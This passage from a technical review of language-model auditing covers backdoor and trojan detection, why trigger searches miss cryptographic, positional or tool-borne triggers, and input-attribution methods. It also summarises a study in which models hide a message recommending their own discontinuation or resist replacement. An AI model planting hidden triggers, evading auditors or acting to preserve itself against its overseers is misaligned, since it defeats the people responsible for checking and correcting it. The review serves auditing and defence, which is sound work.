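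*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) reports detection rates for three methods on 140 sentiment classifiers from a public competition, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger, while Meta Classifier looks for signs of tampering in the weights. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to the paper's figures, assuming a 10% prior chance of a backdoor.

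| Method | Backdoored models detected | Clean models passed | Chance of a backdoor in a model that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 96% | 2.2% |
| DBS | 69% | 83% | 4.0% |
| Meta Classifier | 69% | 100% | 3.3% |

These percentages are valid only if real backdoors resemble the planted ones. Yan and colleagues tested how much this matters by planting their own backdoors and varying how intensively the model trained on the poisoned examples. In 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detection method, both lighter and heavier training made the backdoor harder to detect. On one dataset, Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. At 0%, an auditor learns nothing from a clean result, so a 10% chance of a backdoor stays at 10%.

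They examined why the searches failed in one case. After heavy training, only the exact trigger worked, and the gradients around it gave the search little guidance. After light training, the search could reach the trigger, but the trigger's effect was too weak for the search to recognize it. The models were small classifiers, so the rates may not apply to chatbots. An auditor of a chatbot should still plant backdoors in several ways and report a detection rate for each, because an average can hide a kind of backdoor that the search never finds.

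### Triggers that no feasible search can find

An attacker can make a trigger so hard to find that calibrating a search on ordinary backdoors is irrelevant. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few of its least important digits, without the bank noticing.

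Their most general method uses a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The secret key creates a signature for any message, and the public key lets anyone check a signature but not create one. The company adds a check to the classifier that treats part of each application as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's normal decision. Almost no application passes the check by accident, but the company can use the secret key to alter any application so that it passes.

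This method works on any classifier. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, and most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. An auditor with black-box access can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. White-box access may reveal the signature check, but it doesn't make such an input easier to find, so the auditor could know that the model has a backdoor and still be unable to trigger it.

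Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that an auditor can't detect even with all the weights and the training data, but only for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random features. The company follows the normal training procedure but replaces the random numbers with numbers that only look random. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to solve a problem that researchers believe is infeasible. For one kind of network, the problem is about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For the other, it is sparse principal component analysis, which here means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

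*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deeper networks, but requires a fixed random first layer and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs. The backdoor lets the trainer change an input a great deal while barely changing the output. Untampered networks of this kind also have pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, but no efficient algorithm can find them, under standard cryptographic assumptions. A failed search for such a pair is therefore no evidence that none exists, even in an untampered network.

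*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to some language models, but as Bogdanov and colleagues point out, the method is far from practical, and even the models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled circuits. None of these theorems shows that ordinary training, on clean or poisoned data, produces triggers that are infeasible to find.

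Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a result in the other direction for poisoned data. The attacker can influence the model only through the labels on training examples, which mark the inputs that should get the bad response, so the model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. An auditor with equally many labeled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the auditor to learn this way, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor doesn't work.

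Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attack and the auditor's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds for an auditor whose search has failed, because that auditor has no triggered examples. If the trigger is a random 20-word password, the auditor could learn it from a few such examples but could not guess it without them. The auditor might still recover it if the model leaks its training data or responds to part of the password. Kaneko says the claim covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger.

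### Recognizing a trigger when somebody uses it

A defender who can't find a trigger in advance may still be able to recognize one when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and a normal function f, which outputs 0 or 1.
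2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*. It must differ from f on the trigger but may differ on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which. The defender can see the function's full description.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would find it too easy to hide the backdoor.

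If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on how flexible the class of allowed functions is, usually measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of outputs. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. For example, with a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one output in 10 million, the defender's chance of answering wrongly is around 0.0001, up to a constant factor.

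To win, the defender runs the suspect function on a small random sample of inputs and uses the results to predict its output on the suspicious input. The sample probably contains none of the altered inputs, so the prediction reflects the normal function. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the function's actual output.

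Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defense exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. They also prove that no efficient defense exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, both exist. For some classes, such as decision trees, defense is faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives its output at the end of a branch. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a billion reaches a given branch that is 30 questions long, so the defender can treat any input that reaches such a long branch as suspicious.

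These results don't settle the question for language models either. If a large model's VC dimension is in the billions, the guarantee applies only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion, and only for a defender with unlimited computing power. The impossibility result relies on a deliberate construction. Christiano and colleagues think this construction is unlikely to arise in ordinary training, although they find it plausible that a trained network could be hard to interpret in a looser sense.

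They study backdoors because of a different problem, in which a model learns to cooperate during training and stop cooperating afterwards. No attacker plants this behavior, and nothing makes its trigger random. A defense that learns from the model's outputs may also fail here, since a similar learning process produced the behavior. But a developer has the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks.

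### Finding an input that works but is not the trigger

A search can also produce a behavior without finding the planted trigger. This happened to every team in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The organizers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, to produce harmful strings, such as a dangerous computer command, in response to specific pieces of text. There were 1,000 of these triggers, ten for each of 100 strings. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap."

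The teams had the weights of the models before and after fine-tuning, all 100 harmful strings, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80. The organizers scored each team on recall, which measured how closely its proposed triggers matched the wording of the planted ones, and on how closely the model's output matched the harmful string when the model was given a proposed trigger.

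The results for the smaller model, which Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, include these three:

| Method | Recall | Production of the harmful string |
|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, published version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, who were on the winning team, conclude in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) that no team identified the planted triggers, even though theirs could produce almost any of the harmful strings. Even random sentences similar to the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall, because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance. In a 2026 thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan hypothesizes that the gap between success at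 producing the strings and recall grows with model size.

One reason for the gap is that very many inputs can lead to the same output. There are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. Even if only one in 10⁴⁰ of them produced a particular harmful string, that would be ten million inputs, and only ten of those would be planted triggers.

The planted triggers also didn't stand out from the others. Straznickas and colleagues started their search at known triggers. In the smaller of the final models, the search stayed at only about a third of them and moved from the rest to nearby strings that made the harmful output more likely. A search for the most effective input will therefore usually leave the planted trigger even if it reaches it.

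The input that a search finds may not be the attacker's trigger, so a developer who blocks that input may leave the trigger working. To check whether the input is a sign of tampering, an auditor who has the original model can run the same search on both models and compare how much work the search takes on each. When testing a search on planted backdoors, the auditor should count separately how often it produces the behavior and how often it recovers the trigger.

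The two GCG results in the table also show that a search can fail even when a suitable input exists. An auditor who used the published version might have wrongly concluded that the model could not be made to produce most of the harmful strings. The winning team mainly changed the settings and the objective. The usual objective weights every token of the desired output equally, but when the model always chooses its most likely token, one wrong token can make the rest wrong too. The team therefore gave more weight to the least likely token in the desired output. Tuning the settings alone cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17.

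### Searching the wrong inputs

Every search covers only some kinds of input. The trigger search in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, for example, looks for a token sequence that makes the response as malicious as possible when placed before the prompt. This search can't find a trigger that appears only in a tool's output or after a long conversation. It may also miss a condition such as "any date after 2026", which many different texts can satisfy. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists earlier attacks in which the trigger is a sentence structure, a writing style, or the way a particular model paraphrases text. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) showed that a trigger can depend on the position of the text rather than its content.

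Competitions can avoid this problem by setting limits on the triggers, though a real attacker has no reason to respect them. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a later competition for models that write code, in which participants could propose triggers of at most ten tokens.

The auditor should state which inputs the search covered. "We found no trigger" is too broad if the auditor tried only strings of up to ten tokens, placed before 50 dosage questions, in single-turn conversations without tools. The detection rate should also account for triggers the search didn't cover. Suppose the search finds 90% of triggers of the kind it covers, but only half of all backdoors have such triggers. The overall detection rate is then 45%, so finding nothing lowers a 10% chance of a backdoor to 5.8%, rather than the 1.1% implied by a 90% detection rate.

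An auditor can prove that a small enough set of inputs contains no trigger by trying them all. At a billion runs per second on one of Wu and Hilton's small models, trying all two-token inputs would take about two seconds, all three-token inputs 31 hours, and all four-token inputs 172 years. The proof also requires a reliable judge and a model with its randomness switched off.

For some simple models, an auditor can cover every input without running each one. A decision tree that asks 100 yes-or-no questions has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, but if it has only 1,000 branches, the auditor can check each branch. Nobody knows how to divide a large language model's behavior into such a short list of cases.

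For large models, limiting the probability of a behavior is usually a more realistic goal than proving that it never occurs. If a model gives 300,000 clean replies to prompts drawn from real use, the 3/n rule puts the rate of the behavior in such use at no more than about one in 100,000. This limit holds for any trigger, as long as the test reproduces the dates, tools and conversation lengths of real use. It does not apply when an attacker knows the trigger and can send it at any time.

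### Searching for the wrong behavior

An inverse search also depends on the auditor naming the right behavior. Suppose the medical chatbot's trigger makes it reveal other patients' records. An auditor looking for dangerous doses could try the exact trigger and still record a failure, because the judge would find no dangerous dose in the reply. The teams in the Trojan Detection Challenge knew all 100 harmful strings, but as Straznickas and colleagues point out, a real auditor who receives a model from a competent attacker would have no such list.

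A broader judge helps, but one that looks for anything malicious would still miss Gaperon-8B's backdoor, which is harmless. During pre-training, the model's developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that when the trigger is present, tests for language in the model's internal activity still indicate English through the middle and later layers. An auditor who named the right behavior and looked for early signs of French in those layers would find none.

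Another option is to look for any large change in the model's responses, as Microsoft's scanner does, though it missed five of 41 fixed-output backdoors. This approach raises the risk of false alarms, so the formula above needs a realistic value for f.

Someone else can plant the backdoors and keep the behaviors secret to measure how often the auditor names the wrong behavior. The detection rate is likely to be much lower than in a test where the auditor knows what to look for. If the auditor thinks of the right behavior half the time, half of the triggers are of a kind the search covers, and the search finds 90% of those, the overall detection rate is 22.5%, assuming that thinking of the right behavior is independent of whether the search covers the trigger. Finding nothing would then lower the probability of a backdoor only from 10% to 7.9%.

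## Input attribution: which part of the input caused the behavior

Input attribution means answering the inverse question for a single case by finding which part of a prompt caused a bad reply. This search is much smaller than a search for a trigger among all possible inputs, because a 20-sentence message has only 20 sentences to check. It can still give the wrong answer, because two sentences can cause the reply only in combination, or each can be enough to cause it alone.

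Suppose the medical chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose in reply to a long message. The auditor divides the message into n parts, such as words or sentences. Let N be the set of these parts, and let v(S) be the rate of dangerous replies when the prompt contains only the parts in a subset S. Then v(N) is the elicitation probability of the original message.

Many methods instead define v as the probability of the exact reply the model gave. Computing this takes one run of the model, while estimating a rate requires many sampled replies and a judge. But the probability can change when the rate doesn't. For example, if the reply starts with the user's name, removing the name from the message makes that exact reply much less likely, even if the chatbot recommends dangerous doses as often as before.

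The part of the input that caused a reply may not support it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes finding what caused a reply from finding evidence that supports it, as a citation does. If a leaflet in the prompt allows 8 tablets in 24 hours and the chatbot misreads this as 24 tablets in 8 hours, that line caused the reply but contradicts it.

### Removing one part at a time

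The simplest method, called leave-one-out, removes each part in turn and measures the change:

score of part i = v(N) − v(N without i)

This takes n + 1 values of v, so scoring every token of a 10,000-token prompt takes 10,001. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate all the scores with far fewer. The method gives each token a dial, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (switched off), that reduces the model's attention to that token. The algorithm computes the gradient with respect to all the dials, then measures how the gradient changes along random directions that move every dial at once. It individually switches off only the few tokens whose estimates look least reliable.

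For an error of about ε, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε, however long the prompt is. With ε = 0.01, this is about 215 times a constant. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires the combined effects of many tokens to be small, a condition they call stability. They tested the algorithm on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. Also, switching off attention to a token is not quite the same as deleting it from the text.

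### Redundant cues and Shapley values

Leave-one-out can miss a cause. Suppose the message to the chatbot contains two cues, "I'm a nurse" and "my doctor approved this". The chatbot gives a dangerous dose 90% of the time when either or both cues are present, and never when both are absent. Removing just one cue leaves the rate at 90% because the other is still there, so both get a score of 0.

The Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's earnings among its members, avoids this. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) proposed it as a common measure for explaining model predictions. Imagine adding the parts to an empty prompt one at a time and recording how much each changes the rate when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

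φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out i

Here |S| is the number of parts in S. Two redundant cues can be added in two orders. In each order, the first cue raises the rate by 0.9 and the second adds nothing, so each cue's value is (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45. The values always add up to the total change, v(N) minus the rate with no parts present.

Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The score of 0 is how much the rate falls if the developer blocks one cue and leaves the other. The score of 0.45 is one cue's share of the credit for the 0.9 drop that comes from removing both. No single edit to these cues lowers the rate by 0.45.

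A Shapley value can also be the same for two opposite situations, as it is if the chatbot misbehaves only when both cues are present:

| | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with neither cue | 0 | 0 |
| Rate with one cue | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rate with both cues | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out score of each cue | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of each cue | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A developer would need to block both cues in the first situation but only one in the second. With so few cues, the rates are more useful than either score.

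Redundancy is common, since people often repeat themselves. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents, where leave-one-out fails if every agent has an identical copy that can replace it. A backdoor that responds to part of its trigger can also cause this failure, because the remaining tokens may still activate the behavior when the auditor removes one.

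Leave-one-out scores near zero can also mean that the model never needed the prompt. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that attributes a response to knowledge acquired in training, rather than to the prompt, if no single removal makes the response less likely. This would be wrong if the prompt contained two redundant cues. The auditor can distinguish the two cases by removing both cues together.

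The main drawback of exact Shapley values is that they require computing v for every set of parts. A prompt of 98 sentences has 2⁹⁸ such sets (about 3 × 10²⁹). Auditors can instead average over a random sample of orders, which takes about n evaluations per order. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses attribution to decide which parts of a long prompt to keep, found that leave-one-out is less accurate than Shapley values but reasonable when computation is limited.

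### Integrated gradients

With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients instead of removing parts of the input. The gradient at the original prompt is not enough, because it can be zero even for a part that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

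Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the output to explain, such as the probability of the recorded response. For text, xᵢ is one number in a token's embedding, and the baseline can be an all-zero embedding. A token's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 gradient computations, regardless of how many parts the input has.

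These scores also add up to the total change, F(x) − F(x′). If the model treats the two redundant cues identically, each gets 0.45. The method doesn't always agree with Shapley values. For example, if a function returns the smaller of two numbers, its output rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each number half, because the output stays at zero until both have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

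### Linear surrogates

ContextCite removes many parts at once, at random, and fits a simple model to the results. This simple model is called a surrogate because it stands in for the language model. The procedure has three steps:

1. Make a set of altered prompts, keeping or removing each sentence with equal probability.
2. Compute the probability p of the original response for each altered prompt, and convert it to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a probability does.
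3. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences are present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, ContextCite, scored 98 sentences using 32 altered prompts. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, so ContextCite uses the LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, which was usually true in their data. On question answering and summarization with two small models, ContextCite with 32 altered prompts matched or outperformed scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out. It also ranked a malicious instruction hidden in the prompt as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

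Liaw and colleagues object that surrogates have no accuracy guarantee and can fail when parts interact. The redundant cues interact in this way. If we fit the surrogate directly to the rates, omitting the logit and the LASSO for simplicity, the best linear fit is 0.225 plus 0.45 for each cue present. It predicts a rate of 0.225 with neither cue, where the true rate is 0, and an impossible rate of 1.125 with both. The auditor can detect this kind of failure by testing the surrogate on altered prompts not used in the fit.

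| Method | Evaluations for n parts | For 98 sentences | Score of each redundant cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Shapley values, exact | 2ⁿ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 0.45 |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | about 100n | about 9,800 | about 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations | 20 to 300 | 0.45 |
| ContextCite | the auditor chooses | 32 in the example | 0.45 in the simplified fit |

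If v is a rate that the auditor estimates from 30 sampled replies, every method except integrated gradients takes 30 times as many runs.

### Removed text and unnatural inputs

All of these methods compare the prompt with another input, which may be unlike anything the model normally sees. Deleting "not" from "do not take more than eight" reverses the instruction, and deleting the user's question leaves facts with nothing to answer. ContextCite's altered prompts lack about half their sentences, and integrated gradients pass through blends of embeddings that match no text. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that, with images, a score may drop only because the network never saw such an input in training. An auditor could then mistake the model's reaction to an unusual input for evidence about the missing part.

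The usual remedy is to replace a part instead of deleting it, but the result then depends on the replacement. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares several options. A fixed baseline is simple but often arbitrary. Drawing replacements at random from other data ignores the rest of the input, so "I'm a nurse" might become "I'm nine years old" in a message that later mentions night shifts. Drawing replacements that fit the rest of the input avoids such clashes, but it can give credit to a part the model doesn't use because that part usually occurs alongside one it does use.

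An auditor who suspects a particular cause can instead write a natural edit that changes only that cause. This takes more judgment than deleting sentences automatically, but a language model can now do much of the work.

### CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this kind of investigation with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

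1. **Sample.** The target model responds 30 times to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviors that occur in at least 30% of them. For each behavior, it writes a yes-or-no question that another model will use to judge every response.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator makes 5 to 15 counterfactual edits to the prompt. After each edit, it samples a new batch of responses and measures how the rate of the behavior changed.
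4. **Verify.** An independent judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and CHIVE discards cases with low scores.

An investigation takes about $1 to $2 of computation, not counting the target model's own runs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function, randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including max, then adds min. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave a range that stopped at or near max, such as 2 to 9. The investigator suspected the names of the inputs and tried others:

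| Names of the two inputs | Rate of the error |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

The error mostly depends on the names "max" and "min" appearing together. Replacing "max" alone lowers the error rate by 70 percentage points and replacing "min" alone lowers it by 80, but replacing both with "a" and "b" lowers it by only 84. Shapley values, with "a, b" treated as the absence of both cues, divide those 84 points into 37 for "max" and 47 for "min". The measured effect also depends on the replacement names. An auditor who had tried only "upper" and "lower" would have seen a drop of 30 points and might have concluded that the names were a minor cause.

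Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured rates but not the written explanations, and this case supports their caution. In its report, the investigator rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code, even though asking Gemma to look for bugs had cut the error rate from 87% to 43%.

The edits can also correct a model's own account of its choices. When asked to pick shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always included *Phineas and Ferb*. In its written reasoning, the model attributed this to the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show from the start of the list to the end, Qwen3-8B picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

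### Testing interpretability tools on the edits

Karvonen and colleagues then used the experiments to test tools that read a model's internal activity. A good explanation of a behavior should help somebody predict which edits will change it. They gave a predictor agent a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They used only cases in which the actual change was at least 50 points or at most 15. Leaving out the cases in between reduces the effect of chance, because the difference between two rates near 50%, each estimated from 30 responses, has a margin of error of about 25 points.

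Some predictors saw only the transcript. Others could also make up to five calls to one of three tools. The first, an activation oracle, is a model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. The second, a natural language autoencoder, describes the activity at a chosen token in words. The third, a sparse autoencoder, lists the features active at a chosen token. For Gemma-3-27B, the table shows the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen edit that works higher than a randomly chosen edit that doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5.

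| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, for different numbers of tool calls, and after another model searched overnight for better ways to use the tools.

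The main reason seems to be that the tools described the edited feature and the behavior but not the link between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 edits that changed the behavior. Only three of those edits had a description, among those the predictor requested, stating that the feature caused the behavior. Vaguer hints were common but added almost nothing to what the predictor could get from the transcript.

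Some hints were misleading. A user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch usually set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default eliminated the behavior. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32 that changing the default would matter.

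The same kinds of tool have helped in audits of models with implanted behaviors. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an implanted behavior often shows up in the model's internal activity as a concept unrelated to the prompt, which makes it easy to notice. The cause of a natural behavior is usually already in the prompt, so the auditor learns nothing new by finding it again in the internal activity.

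The tools may still be useful despite these results. Predicting an edit's effect has no practical value in itself, because anyone who can run the target model can make the edit and observe what happens. Karvonen and colleagues point out that developers mostly use such tools where no clean edit exists, for example to find out whether a model recognized a test without mentioning it. Most of CHIVE's cases are also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer internal representation. The test also excluded methods that change the model's internal activity, because these come close to running the experiment. Still, failing on simple cases with checkable answers is a bad sign for harder ones, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive.

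### Training a model to predict the effect of edits

CHIVE's experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues used them to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to predict from their own transcripts whether a given edit would change their behavior.

They then tested the models on a different task. A user describes a dispute and adds an opinion about who is in the wrong, and the model must say whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model improved much less, from answering yes in 0% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict to 11%, with no false alarms. On new CHIVE cases, both models came close to Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

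This improvement does not seem to come from introspection. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did. Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama did. When the models were trained to write full explanations, these helped weaker models predict the effect of edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

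### From single cases to general causes

Editing one prompt reveals what mattered in that prompt. To find out whether something like a threat of replacement generally makes models misbehave, an auditor has to vary it across many situations. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute did this to measure how 12 features of a situation affect what they call unsanctioned behavior, meaning actions that go against human intentions or norms.

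Six of the factors are strategic, meaning they should matter to a model pursuing a goal. These are whether the model has a stated goal, whether that goal conflicts with what people around it want, whether it faces replacement, whether anyone will review its actions, whether misbehaving would achieve anything, and whether its reasoning is private. The other six include instructions to act independently, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material.

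Järviniemi and colleagues built these factors into 11 simulated environments, with a few exceptions. In one, an assistant that selects messages for a chief executive can hide a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. They set the factors independently and at random for each run, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. They then fitted a logistic regression:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

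Here p is the probability of unsanctioned behavior, Fᵢ is the setting of factor i, cᵢ is its effect, and b is a starting level that differs for each model and environment. This equation has the same form as ContextCite's surrogate, with features of a situation in place of sentences. The regression is Bayesian. It starts with a broad range of plausible values for each effect and narrows that range using the data, so every estimate has a measure of uncertainty.

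Effects on this scale are odds ratios. A change from 1% to 2% and a change from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, so they count as equally large. Järviniemi and colleagues chose to study changes because an absolute rate is hard to interpret. A model that resists shutdown in an elaborate scenario may have a tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may be able to push it into almost any behavior. Removing the threat of shutdown and keeping everything else the same helps to distinguish these explanations.

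### Circular analysis

The first versions of these environments typically produced no unsanctioned behavior, so Järviniemi and colleagues had to modify them until some appeared. This can make an irrelevant part of the input look like the cause. Suppose an auditor writes 50 versions of a scenario with a threat and runs each one 20 times, and the true rate of the behavior is 2% with or without the threat. There is a 95% chance that at least one version will show the behavior two or more times, an apparent rate of at least 10%. If the auditor picks that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall, and the threat will seem to have caused the behavior.

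Running the chosen version again with the threat would expose this error, but a subtler one would remain. The auditor has tuned the wording with the threat in place, so almost any change might weaken its effect. To reduce both problems, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each modification on randomly chosen factor settings and models. This helps only partly, because their random settings favored conditions they expected to cause trouble, such as goal conflict, which was present in 75% of runs. Randomization also can't make the environments typical of ordinary use.

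### What the factors explained

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. When a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect in a particular model and environment, it increased unsanctioned behavior 92% of the time. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything had little effect, which is some evidence that these models were not carefully pursuing consequences. But the environments often conveyed this factor more subtly than the others.

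Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two groups of factors using a two-player Shapley value. They measured how much the strategic factors improved the regression's fit when added before the other group and when added after it, then averaged the two improvements. The strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of the total improvement, and for between 30% and 70% in most models.

The effect of goal conflict depends heavily on what counts as misbehavior. It was especially large in recent Claude models, mainly because of one environment in which a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase. The models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending it, which counted as unsanctioned behavior. When Järviniemi and colleagues excluded this environment and three others with debatable definitions of misbehavior, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank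 greatly in the more capable half of the models. Some Claude models also frequently recognized that they were being tested, which makes their results harder to apply to real use.

The regression assumes that each factor adds a fixed amount to the log odds, so it can't represent two factors that substitute for each other, like the redundant cues. Järviniemi and colleagues checked only briefly for such interactions and found nothing significant. For a few models and environments, they estimated how well any method could predict the behavior from the settings. Even with details specific to each environment added, the regression captured only about half of that predictability on average. Interactions may account for some of the rest.

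### Attribution depends on forward runs

Auditors compare forward queries at two or more inputs, whether they delete a sentence, rename an input or remove a threat. Integrated gradients also run the model forward before computing each gradient. Attribution therefore has the same problems as forward measurement, including judge errors and the many samples needed to measure rare behaviors. CHIVE requires a behavior to appear in at least 30% of replies, which would exclude the medical chatbot's dosage questions, where only 1% of replies are dangerous. An auditor would need about 4,700 replies to each version of the question to have an 80% chance of detecting, at 95% confidence, an edit that halves that rate.

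Input attribution covers only causes that are in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues discuss a model that replied in Russian to an English prompt because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Editing the prompt could show which prompts trigger this behavior, but not how the model learned it.

Attribution also does not find behaviors that nobody has seen. If the auditor has a message containing the chatbot's trigger phrase, removing one phrase at a time will probably identify the trigger quickly, since the rate of dangerous doses falls from 90% to almost nothing without it. But if all the recorded failures came from ordinary dosage questions, the auditor could explain every one of them without learning that the trigger exists.

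## Audits that use both directions

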